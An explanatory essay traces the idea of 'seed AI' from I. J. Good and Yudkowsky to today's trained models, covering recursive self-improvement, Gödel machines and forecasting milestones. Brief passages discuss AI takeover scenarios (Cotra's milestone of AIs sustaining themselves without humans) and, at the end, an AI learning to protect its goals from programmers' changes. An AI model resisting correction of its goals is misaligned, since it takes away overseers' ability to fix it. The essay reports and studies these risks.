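# Seed AI: the original idea of a self-improving machine, its assumptions, and how AI is built today

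## Programmed AI, trained AI and the idea of a self-improving machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and its risks, published the term "seed AI" in 1998. It means an AI designed to understand and rewrite its own source code, starting below human intelligence and eventually surpassing it. For years, people who expected machine intelligence to take off suddenly watched for a program of this kind. The concept combines two older ideas. The first is an argument that machines able to design machines would keep improving very fast and without human help. The second is an assumption that programmers write an AI line by line, as text that a clever enough program could read and edit. Forecasters still use the argument, but the assumption fits today's AI badly because most of what a leading system does now comes from training rather than from code that developers write.

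### Good's argument

The argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
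4. Those machines could design better ones again. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good added that this machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The machine could plausibly improve on its own design. People designed it, and anything far better than people at designing machines should be able to produce a better design than theirs, unless theirs is already the best possible.

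Good wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but the claim needs more support. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor manages a 5 per cent improvement, the next one 2.5 per cent, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than the last, yet the series levels off about 21 per cent above the first. An explosion requires each gain in intelligence to produce a comparable gain in the next generation. The philosopher David Chalmers named this premise the proportionality thesis, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) that Chalmers's own version of the argument assumes it.

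The argument also starts with a machine already far beyond the best human designers, and Good's four steps don't cover how people get that far, what the machine looks like or what it runs on. The paper has no blueprint, but Good had guesses about all this, kept separate from the argument. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, to work on an enormous number of things in parallel, and to learn from reward and punishment under an instructor, much as a child does. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars, and Good doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million before seeing results. Good also thought that if someone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. In an aside about a science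 fiction machine that refuses to design its own replacement, Good remarked that it could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment", which here means more hardware.

Good had given a rougher version six years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He argued that once a machine is good enough, which might cost $100 million, people can have it design a better one, and an explosion will "clearly" occur. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to this critical point, so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many.

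Others tied the idea more closely to software. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1966 that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement. This is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning improvement that also raises the system's ability to make further improvements. In 2015, Yampolskiy suggested reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement".

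### Behaviour as code

Good's 1959 lecture also distinguished two ways to build an intelligent machine, a distinction that matters more now than it did then. One way is to imitate the brain. The other is to analyse an activity that takes intelligence, work out how to do it, and write a program that does it. Most researchers of the time had chosen the second way, and had written programs that played chess and checkers and proved theorems in logic and geometry. Research on neural networks continued, but in the 1990s most people still imagined a thinking machine as a very large and very clever program.

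The text of a program is its source code, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the human-readable instructions, in a programming language, that determine how a piece of software operates. Everything a system of this kind does results from some passage in that text. The programmer may not foresee the results (chess programs have beaten the people who wrote them), but the programmer wrote the rules, and anyone who knows the language can read them.

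Good's lecture gives the small example of a machine that tells squares from circles on a grid of light-sensitive points. A programmer can define a square on the grid exactly, as a shape with four straight sides, four right angles and all sides equal. If the owner later decides that oblongs should count as squares too, the programmer deletes the line that requires equal sides. The change takes a minute and leaves the treatment of circles unchanged, which a colleague can confirm by reading the code.

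The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt wanted a machine that would sort the same shapes without anyone defining them. He designed the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that an experimenter trained by strengthening the connections that led to right answers. In 1959 Good had heard only a rumour that a perceptron could tell squares from circles. Almost all leading AI systems now descend from Rosenblatt's approach.

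### Behaviour as weights

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and each layer passes numbers to the next. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength. The weights determine what the network does with an input, and training sets the weights. The training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is whatever comes next in it.

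Developers do this in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as a process in which the model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples, rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones, alternating between training and testing until it does what they want. They then put a scaffold around the finished model, ordinary code that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure.

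The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Software 2.0* (2017), treated the weights as a new kind of program, one that no human writes because there are too many weights. Karpathy had millions in mind. By 2023 a widely used model, Llama 70B, had 70 billion, which would take more than two thousand years to read at one per second. Simon Willison pointed out in a note on one of Karpathy's lectures that these weights fill a 140-gigabyte file, at two bytes each.

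The program that produces all these numbers can be very short. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is 200 lines of Python that train a small language model and then run it. The file covers the training texts, the structure of the network, the rule for adjusting the weights, and the loops for training and use. Karpathy calls everything beyond that "just efficiency", though a company that trains on a hundred thousand chips at once needs far more code than this to keep them all busy. None of that extra code holds what the model has learned about chemistry or French, which is stored in the weights.

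Karpathy has also compared training to compiling, which turns source code into machine instructions that people can hardly read. In a passage that Willison (2022) quoted, he likens the training data and the outline of the network to source code, and the trained network to the compiled file. On this analogy, an AI that examined its own weights would be like a programmer who has the compiled program but has lost the source.

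A trained network has no line about equal sides that a developer could delete to make it accept oblongs as squares. Instead, the developer collects pictures of oblongs, labels them "square" and trains the network further, which shifts a great many weights a little. The developer then has to test the result, because the same shift may have made the network accept diamonds or made it worse at circles, and nobody can tell by looking at the weights. Changing how a language model answers a question works the same way, with example answers in place of pictures. As a shortcut, the developer can add an instruction or a filter to the scaffold, which can change what users see but leaves the weights as they were.

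### Compute, experiments and algorithmic progress

Training takes compute, that is, computing power: chips, the buildings and electricity they need, and the software that runs them. Running a finished model for its users takes compute as well, and so does research. The sums are very large. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI development.)

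Much of the research compute goes to experiments, which are training or test runs done to find out whether an idea works. Suppose a researcher thinks of a new rule for adjusting weights. The researcher trains two small models that differ only in this rule and compares them. If the new rule works better, the researcher repeats the comparison with larger models, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. A company waits for these results before risking the idea in a final training run, which produces the model it releases.

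The preparation costs more than the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two for three companies, using stock-market filings for the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, 12 per cent of Z.ai's and 23 per cent of MiniMax's. The rest went on experiments to find out what to do and on other work, such as generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. The sample is small, and the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about a single video model. The figures also measure money, and Denain and Wu caution that experiments use their chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the gap in actual calculations may be smaller.

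Successful experiments lead to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. If a new method takes 1,000 hours of chip time to get a result that used to take 2,000, the software has become twice as efficient, and the company can save the other 1,000 hours or use them for a stronger model. Better ideas can therefore partly replace hardware. Laboratories with little compute rely on this, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of one that found important new methods. But the article also notes that testing whether a method still works at large scale often takes a lot of compute.

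To improve itself, a programmed AI could edit a line of its code and run the new version at once, but a trained model that edits its training program still needs data, chips and time to produce a new model. Good's argument covers both cases, since designing a training run is also an intellectual activity, but it includes nothing about how long one round of improvement takes or what it costs.

### What a milestone is

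People who forecast the course of AI often use milestones, which are events defined in advance that forecasters try to date and everyone else can watch for. A milestone is useful if people can recognise it when it happens and something important follows from it.

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is defined so loosely that people can disagree about whether it already exists. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether one model, Claude Opus 4.5, already met that definition. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world, thought it did not, but found the question hardly worth arguing about, because phrases like "cognitive tasks" mean different things to different people. Cotra proposes replacing AGI with a more definite milestone, the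 point at which a population of AIs, with the chips, power plants and robots they depend on, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra chose this milestone because AIs that wiped out humanity before reaching it would also destroy themselves. Cotra still expects an ambiguous period in which people do odd jobs in the system and nobody knows whether it could manage without them.

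In a later post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers an important milestone that could pass unnoticed, the moment when AIs could first keep AI research moving, however slowly, with no humans involved. Nobody would hand over the research when AIs could barely do it, so nobody would run the test, and Cotra would not be totally shocked to learn that the moment had already passed. Cotra also writes that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

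Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This milestone would be hard to recognise, because the definition covers every intellectual activity of every person, and people could argue for years over one neglected skill. But Good's argument uses only one of those activities, the design of machines. A machine that far surpassed people at that would start the same chain of successors even if it wrote bad poetry, so the intelligence explosion may begin before any machine meets the full definition.

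## What a seed AI is

### The definition, 1998 to 2002

In September 1998 Yudkowsky announced a half-finished web page, *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), to an internet mailing list. ("Transhuman" here means more intelligent than any human.) The page was already 210 kilobytes long and had a chapter headed "Seed AIs". Yudkowsky wrote it in response to the philosopher Max More, who disputed that an AI as intelligent as a human would lead to one more intelligent than humans, a step that Good's argument leaves out. Yudkowsky tried to list the principles that would govern an AI's progress, and realised that the list needed its own page.

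Yudkowsky defined "seed AI" in November 1999, after another member of the list dismissed as "crap" the idea that a seed AI might become humanity's enemy. In *Re: AI* (1999), he replied that he had invented the term, and that it meant an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. Such an AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to create nanotechnology. When the other member asked what it would mean for a program to "understand" anything, Yudkowsky answered in *Re: seed AI* (1999) with a link to the part of his web page on representing, noticing, understanding and inventing.

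General intelligence, the ability to think about any subject and not just one, took up more and more of the later texts. Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) as both a guide to building a "self-improving or 'seed' AI" and a document introducing a theory of general intelligence. The title of a 2001 web document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, named both subjects. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a book chapter not printed until 2007, gives the most compact definition. It defines a seed AI as any AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself.

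Under the 1999 wording, a program becomes a seed AI once it understands its own code. The 2002 wording applies earlier, from the day its makers start building it for self-understanding, even if it cannot yet understand any of its code. The later wording suits the word "seed" better, but it is a poor test of whether a seed AI exists, because anyone can design a program for self-understanding and fail to achieve it.

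### Modules and a sense for code

Yudkowsky did not believe in a master algorithm. In 2002 he blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle lies behind intelligence as a few equations lie behind physics. He wanted a large set of specialised parts that work together. Some of the parts would deal with particular subjects, and he called these domain modules, or "domdules". Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, defined them by four abilities, which are easiest to follow with one of his own examples, a module for a company's cash flow:

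- **Represent:** the module has data structures that mirror the subject, such as entries for payments, dates and accounts.
- **Notice:** it detects simple facts about them, for instance that a payment is late or that two sums match.
- **Understand:** it connects these facts to goals and purposes. The late payment matters because the company has to pay wages on Friday.
- **Invent:** it starts from a goal and produces a design that meets it, such as a payment schedule that keeps the account above zero.

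Other modules would handle matters that come up in every subject, such as causes and goals. The system could then apply a skill it had learned in one subject to another. If it knew how to look for anomalies, it would need only a little experience to find them in cash flow.

Any competent programmer in 1999 could have written the code for representing and noticing. Most of the problem of AI lies in understanding and inventing, and Yudkowsky had no finished design for either. He wrote that even the first and simplest system in his plan was "simply an idea", and that turning it into a design would take at least a month of thought.

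A seed AI also needs a module for source code, which Yudkowsky modeled on human vision. When a person looks at a knife, the visual cortex picks out the edge before the person thinks about what a sharp edge is good for, so the person doesn't have to work out from first principles that the edge is there. People have no such module for code, and Yudkowsky compared human programmers to blind painters. In *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), he describes a person who reads a tic-tac-toe program line by line, infers what each line should do, and soon loses track of how the lines correspond to the game.

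A "codic cortex" would give an AI the missing sense. For example, it could run every line of a program on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to get a rough picture of what each line does. Features such as a missing safety check would then stand out as an edge does to the eye. The codic cortex would not write anything, and it would be useless without the rest of the mind to form concepts from what it detects. But Yudkowsky thought that an AI with this sense might beat people at programming well before it matched them in general intelligence.

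### One improvement, step by step

A young seed AI would understand only small pieces of itself, so Yudkowsky expected it to begin with small components, each with a clear measure of performance that the programmers supply. One possible measure he mentioned was how fast the system retrieves a concept from memory. Suppose the system stores 10,000 concepts in a list, in the order it learned them, and a short routine finds a concept by name.

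1. The programmers define the measure. It is the average number of comparisons per search over a thousand test searches, and a single wrong result counts as failure. The existing routine starts at the top of the list and checks every name in turn, so it needs about 5,000 comparisons on average.
2. The code module represents the routine, runs it on many inputs, and notices that the work grows in step with the length of the list.
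3. The system connects this fact to the routine's purpose, which is to find a concept by name. Nothing in that purpose requires the list to be in order of learning.
4. It invents a replacement. It sorts the list alphabetically and writes a new routine that looks at the middle name, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. Fourteen comparisons are always enough, since halving 10,000 fourteen times leaves less than one.
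5. It runs the thousand tests on both versions and installs the better one.

If searching the list used to take a fifth of the system's running time, the whole system now runs about 25 per cent faster. It produces the same ideas as before, but sooner. The extra speed may or may not help it find another improvement, and Yudkowsky expected such secondary gains to be small as long as the AI had rewritten only a few of its components.

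The example also has a flaw, because the programmers measured only searches and their tests would miss the extra work of adding a concept to a sorted list. In the old list this took one step, because the new name went at the end. In a sorted list, making room in the right place can mean moving thousands of entries. The programmers have to notice the omission and correct the measure themselves, which is one reason a young seed AI would still depend on them.

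Yudkowsky called the full loop "strong" self-improvement. Human culture improves itself only weakly, because every discovery makes the next one easier but the brains that make the discoveries stay much the same. In a seed AI, an improvement can change the system that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky did not conclude from this how fast progress would be. The AI's intelligence is very weak at first, so early progress could be slower than exponential, and later progress could be faster.

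### The plan of 1999 and its reversal

*The Plan to Singularity* lays out Yudkowsky's plan for building a seed AI, starting from the software of the time. ("Singularity" here means the creation of intelligence greater than human.) He set a deadline of 2010, and preferred 2005, because he believed that nanotechnology would soon be able to wipe out humanity and he wanted a superhuman AI to exist first.

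He had worked out the steps backwards from the seed AI, so the early ones look like ordinary software projects. The first product was a programming language called Flare. Flare programs and data would be written in XML, a text format that lets people label any part of a document. Programmers could then attach notes on what a piece of code is for, and an AI could use the notes later. Flare had no final design yet, but its design notes ran to half a megabyte.

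The AI would come in a series called Aicore. Aicore One, or "Chrystalyn", would be a free, open-source framework with the general modules built in, and any programmer could add a module for a new subject. It could not alter its own architecture or learn a new subject unaided. Yudkowsky wanted it to make software cheaper to write and debug so that businesses would adopt it. An industry would grow around it, as one had around the free operating system Linux, and the industry's programmers would supply most of the modules. With Aicore Two, copies of the system around the world would share the tricks they had learned.

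After some years there would be enough modules for the "self-optimizing compiler". An ordinary compiler only turns source code into machine instructions, but this one would translate any program into Flare and then into fast machine code, so the AI would have access to every part of its own program. Yudkowsky thought the result would be a superbly optimised design, but not a new one. Aicore Three would learn to connect its own modules, which people had done by hand until then. The last step was Elisson, the seed AI of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Its makers would explain every level of it in a form Elisson could use, from the lowest code to the reasons behind the design, and give it the goal of thinking better.

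The schedule was tight. Yudkowsky allowed two to three years for an Aicore One that "does something cool" and about another year for a version fit for business. He expected a large user base to take at least four years, which he admitted made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". That left six years for the compiler, Aicore Three and Elisson. He gave no schedule for them because he thought it pointless to plan so far ahead.

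Yudkowsky abandoned most of the plan soon afterwards. After the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000, he added a note that much of the document was obsolete. He wrote that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute did not intend to use open-source development, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages.

This was close to the opposite of his original argument, which was that a mind is too complex for any one project with a realistic budget and that a private effort would probably be too slow. The only reason he gave for the change was a better theoretical understanding of seed AI, set out in the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He wrote that this understanding "may" allow a team to manage with fewer resources, and he kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder.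 The familiar picture of a small private team building the entire seed therefore comes from the revised plan. In the original plan, a dedicated team finished the job after a whole industry had done much of the work.

### Small in intelligence, large in effort

The reference entry on seed AI on the forum LessWrong describes a program that would probably start with "a minimal intelligence" and rewrites itself "without human intervention". Yudkowsky expected the seed to start far below human intelligence, but he did not expect the program to be short or easy to write.

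In the plan, he called coding a mind "a huge project" that needs a tremendous amount of original work, and he rejected the view that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. In 2002 he wrote that "primitive does not mean architecturally simple". The first working version might be a "complete but imbecilic mind", with every necessary part present but crude. In a post that year, *Re: AI:This is how we do it* (2002), he guessed that about 80 per cent of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into making that intelligence self-improving, and 10 per cent into making it friendly to people.

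*Milestones for GISAI* (2001), where GISAI stands for *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, illustrates what the 80 per cent involves. Once the parts work separately, the programmers get them to produce one thought together. Yudkowsky calls this thought "choreographed" because the programmers decide in advance what it will be and debug the machinery until it appears. They also write the content of a concept, such as "three billiard balls", by hand. Later they delete it and put the AI in a simulated world where the concept is obvious and useful, to see whether the AI forms it unaided. Yudkowsky guessed that after many such steps, people could teach the system to play tic-tac-toe.

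Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that, after half a century of failed attempts, sceptics had come to call the idea of an AI that learns and improves itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy". Yudkowsky had already conceded much of this in 2002. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI" and that seed AI does not avoid the problem of general intelligence "by bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". He thought a program without significant intelligence would never get past the level of an optimizing compiler.

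He disagreed with them about what happens afterwards. If people can bring an AI up to roughly human intelligence, they have solved the problem of improving its code. Yudkowsky thought it "the height of biological chauvinism" to insist that an equally intelligent AI could never solve the same problem. This is a reasonable argument, but it applies only after people have done the hard part of building such an AI. It also addresses only whether the AI could improve itself, not how much or how fast.

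The popular reading does have some basis. Yudkowsky also wrote in 2001 that runaway improvement could conceivably start before the AI had anything like human intelligence. He thought he knew how to build parts that would be sufficient for runaway improvement, but he could not tell which were necessary. To be safe, he wanted people to prepare for an early start.

### Neighbouring ideas

The best-known ancestor of seed AI is the child machine that Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He suggested that people could program a child's mind and then educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. He imagined the child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's. A seed AI also begins below adult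 intelligence, but Yudkowsky wanted it to start with a great deal of mechanism, and in 2002 he complained that "blank-slate" thinking still held AI back. A seed AI improves by redesigning its own mechanism, while the child machine relies on a teacher to fill its blank sheets. Today's language models are closer to Turing's notebook, because their weights are like blank sheets that the training data fills.

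An optimizing compiler is a compiler that also rearranges code to make it run faster. Like a small seed AI, it can do this to its own source code, but it gains speed only once, because the new compiler applies the same rules as the old one. If the new compiler processes that source code again, it produces the same compiler. In the example of the concept list, an optimizing compiler could make each comparison quicker, but it would still make 5,000 of them. Reducing that number to fourteen requires recognising that the routine is there to find names and that the order of the list doesn't matter.

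Evolving programs can produce new designs. The experimenter makes many copies of a program with random changes, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. Yudkowsky described evolution as designing and testing with zero intelligence in the designing. It has trouble with improvements that require two changes at once, such as the faster search, which needs both a sorted list and a new search routine. Sorting the list doesn't help while the old routine still checks it from the top, and the new routine gives wrong results on an unsorted list, so the tests will tend to eliminate any copy with only one of the changes. A programmer plans both together, and Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to do the same. He accepted that directed evolution could help with small, well-defined tasks, but asked why anyone building an AI would leave the designing to chance.

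The Gödel machine is the most exact of these proposals. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary problem solver, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it may assume about its environment, and its goal. The goal is a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, at time *T*:

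*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof of one particular statement:

*u*(make this rewrite now) > *u*(keep the present program and go on searching)

When it finds such a pair, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the machine might still find if it waited. A rewrite that passes is therefore worth more than waiting for another, so Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal. The machine doesn't have to calculate either quantity, only to prove which is larger. The proof can be easy, for instance when a rewrite doubles the speed of a routine that the machine will use for as long as it runs.

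Unlike the seed AI in the example, a Gödel machine could not install the faster search of its concept list just because it did well in a thousand tests. It would have to prove that the change would be a net benefit over its whole remaining lifetime, counting the slower storage of new concepts, which the programmers forgot to measure. This protects it from a careless measure, but it needs axioms from which it can work out how often it will learn something new. It must also reject any improvement that it cannot prove is beneficial. Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some useful rewrites may therefore be impossible for it to justify even with unlimited computing power, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory for proofs.

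The LessWrong entry presents the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification of a seed AI. The machine does rewrite its own code, as the definition requires. But Yudkowsky never required a seed AI to prove that its changes were improvements, and he thought its makers had to build general intelligence into it before self-improvement could achieve much. Schmidhuber's machine can begin with a mediocre problem solver and a systematic search for proofs, which brings it closer to the bootstrapping that Yudkowsky rejected. In practice, such proofs are nearly impossible to get. According to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision*, most current attempts at self-rewriting AI rely on benchmark scores instead, much as the seed AI in the example relied on its thousand test searches.

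## Seed AI as a milestone

A seed AI is a kind of program, so a forecaster who wants to use it as a milestone has to choose an event in its development. The milestone could be when its developers first run it, when it first improves part of itself, when it contributes more to its own improvement than they do, or when it could keep improving without them. These events could be years apart, and some matter far more than others.

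The moment a seed AI is first switched on is easy to date but usually unimportant, because Yudkowsky expected a new seed AI to be capable of very little. He was concerned, however, about Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that could modify its own rules of thumb. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that Lenat took "a real (albeit tiny) risk" when he first switched it on, because nobody had run such a system before and so nobody could be sure that it would not take off. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists took seriously a chance, allegedly three in a million, that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and eventually wrote a paper to rule it out. As far as he knew, nobody had considered the equivalent danger from Eurisko. The comparison is only partly fair, because Lenat had no equations for the growth of intelligence like those the physicists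 had for nuclear reactions in air.

The first self-improvement, such as the faster concept search, is also a small event, because nearly all the progress still comes from the programmers. It begins what Yudkowsky called "self-encapsulation". The AI has now helped write one of its own components, so any later gain in its intelligence, whoever produces it, gives the AI a chance to improve that component again.

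The other two events matter more and are easy to confuse. Suppose a project makes 100 improvements a year, 90 by the programmers and 10 by the AI. If the AI would keep making its 10 a year without the programmers, it is already independent, although its share is small. Now suppose the AI makes 90 and the programmers make 10, but all 90 are refinements of those 10. Although the AI makes most of the improvements, its progress would run out soon after the programmers left.

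### The epochs

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky divided the development of a seed AI into "epochs", with a separate list for each thing that changes. Three of the lists have four epochs each:

| Epoch | Understanding of code | Kind of self-improvement | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Rearranges code but keeps its method, like an optimizing compiler | Applies a few rigid routines until they find nothing more | Helps the programmers no more than an ordinary compiler does |
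| Second | Changes the method, guided by simple beliefs about what the code is for | Searches for improvements, but needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains | Improves a handful of components, too few to speed up the project |
| Third | Connects simple measures, such as search speed, to particular methods, and so can invent and test new ones | Always has many small improvements in view, but only the programmers open up new kinds | Does a significant part of the work, while the programmers supply almost all the creativity |
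| Fourth | Connects an idea of intelligence as a whole to its own thinking and code, and can add a new process that contributes to it | Sometimes becomes clever enough to see new kinds of improvement | Makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time |

An AI can be further along in one column than in another. An AI that invents the faster concept search has connected a measure of speed to a particular method, so it has reached the third epoch in understanding code. If that search is one of only a handful of routines it can improve, it is still in the second epoch for its share of the work. Yudkowsky also warned that an AI able to invent a method may not invent a good one. It could reach the bottom of the first column and still propose only changes that its programmers would reject.

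In 2002, he thought even the second epoch of understanding was out of reach. His example was an AI that works out for itself what two programs have in common when they store the same items in different ways, which coding models now do routinely.

A fourth list grades overall intelligence. A tool-level AI does what its programmers specify, or learns a single subject by a method they chose. A prehuman AI has at least some mind-like behaviour and some parts that people would recognise from their own minds. Yudkowsky wrote that a toaster oven is not a "prehuman chef", but a general kitchen robot might be. An infrahuman AI thinks in basically the same way as humans but much less well, except in a few subjects where it has a special advantage. He suggested testing for this level by asking whether people who talk to the AI recognise it as a mind.

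As Yudkowsky pointed out, all four lists stop early. The last column of the table ends at the fourth epoch, before one in which the AI contributes about as much as the programmers and another in which it contributes more. The column on self-improvement also omits its natural last stage, "open-ended self-improvement", in which the AI uses up all the improvements it can see but has by then become clever enough to see the next set without the programmers' help. He left these stages out because AI researchers treated the subject as taboo after earlier claims of human-level machines had fallen short. The two events that a forecaster would most want to date therefore appear only in the discussion after the lists.

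### The Transcend Point

Yudkowsky had already named one of them four years earlier. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) described the growth of a seed AI with three quantities. Power is the AI's computing power. Efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence depends on both. A more intelligent AI can optimise its own code better, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence again.

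In the short run, computing power is fixed, so self-improvement depends on how much efficiency each gain in intelligence brings. If it brings too little, the gains shrink and the AI gets stuck, or "bottlenecks". At the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence brings enough efficiency to produce another gain at least as large, or large enough to keep the self-improvement going. The Singularity Point comes later, when the AI is also intelligent enough to increase its computing power, for instance by designing better circuits. The Transcend Point is therefore a threshold for software on existing hardware. It marks when the AI can keep improving on its own, not when it does most of the work, since the definition doesn't compare the AI with its programmers.

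Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would reach the Transcend Point when it understood its own architecture. Until then it could only tune the parts it had, and he noted that Eurisko's acknowledged weakness was that it could not program new domains for itself. Once the AI passed this barrier, he expected it to "go all the way", but he attached "no great force" to the claim that this was the last barrier. He also thought that computing power might matter as much as all the details of architecture, and that a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the power of a human brain or only a tenth.

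### Bostrom's crossover

In *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the other event its usual name, the crossover. After this point, a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" and no longer "by work performed upon it by others". In *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), part of a reading-group guide to the book, Katja Grace restates this as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs.

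Grace gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. Google's employees also search the web, for perhaps a couple of minutes a day, or 0.5 per cent of their working time. The improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their working time, so their next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products did nearly everything its employees needed for their work, a 10 per cent improvement would make them almost 10 per cent more productive, and Google would have reached the crossover. Grace found this hard to imagine even for Google.

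When an AI reaches the crossover depends on who counts as the "others". Yudkowsky's list compares the AI with its own programmers. Bostrom also counts work by the rest of the world that the project can use, which for a modern system would include published research and better chips. Grace compares two simple model projects that start at a tenth the size of the world and grow equally fast at first. One supplies all its own inputs, so it begins at the crossover. The other also draws on the whole world's work, so it reaches the crossover only when it is as large as the world. An AI could therefore outdo every programmer in its own company long before it reached Bostrom's crossover.

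Bostrom placed the crossover somewhere during the "takeoff", which he defined as starting when a machine roughly matches a typical human adult who has the information and tools available in 2014. In 1998, Yudkowsky guessed that there would be a long bottleneck, then a "sharp snap upwards" that would begin below human level and quickly pass it. Human-level AI could therefore serve as an early warning of the crossover on Bostrom's account, but might not on Yudkowsky's.

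### Why human-level AI seemed less important

In 2002, Yudkowsky called human equivalence a "chimera". He thought an AI could remain below or above human level for a long time, but not at it. For an AI to reach human level and stay there, every way of improving it further would have to stop working at exactly that level. He saw no reason to expect this, because humans were merely the first species clever enough to build up culture quickly and wonder about their own intelligence, and evolution had not hit a known limit when it produced them.

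Hardware offers one such route. In the roughly five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, the front part of the brain grew about sixfold relative to what is normal for primates. When Yudkowsky was writing, computing power per dollar was doubling every eighteen months, and he calculated that at this rate it would grow sixfold in 3.9 years. This comparison covers hardware alone, and a program becomes more intelligent only if it can use the extra power.

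An AI would also be unlikely to have the human balance of skills. Yudkowsky had imagined combining the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the chess computer Deep Blue to make a player who could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed, so it would be far beyond human level overall.

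In his 1998 reply to Max More, he had also made the best case that AI might stall at human level. He admitted that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mark a bottleneck for minds in general. If AIs were going to get stuck somewhere, "the same place as all the other sentients" was a reasonable guess. He answered that human brains do not redesign themselves, so their limits are weak evidence about a system that does. Still, he accepted that an AI with an unlucky combination of intelligence, efficiency and power could stay at human level for up to ten years.

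The argument from coincidence works well against a permanent ceiling at human level. It works less well against a long delay there, because it assumes that an AI's progress doesn't depend on human abilities. A system that learns from human writing does depend on them, since its examples contain only what humans know, so it would not be a coincidence if it slowed down near human level in some subjects.

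Human-level AI is also a bad deadline for making an AI safe if the AI might pass that level quickly or take off before reaching it. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for a system that acts to benefit people and not to harm them. He wanted the essentials of its goals in place before a hard takeoff, meaning a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours, was "even remotely possible". The deadline was that early because an AI that understands its goals may also learn to protect them from change. So while programmers can still alter the AI from outside, they have to prepare it to accept that its goals might be wrong.

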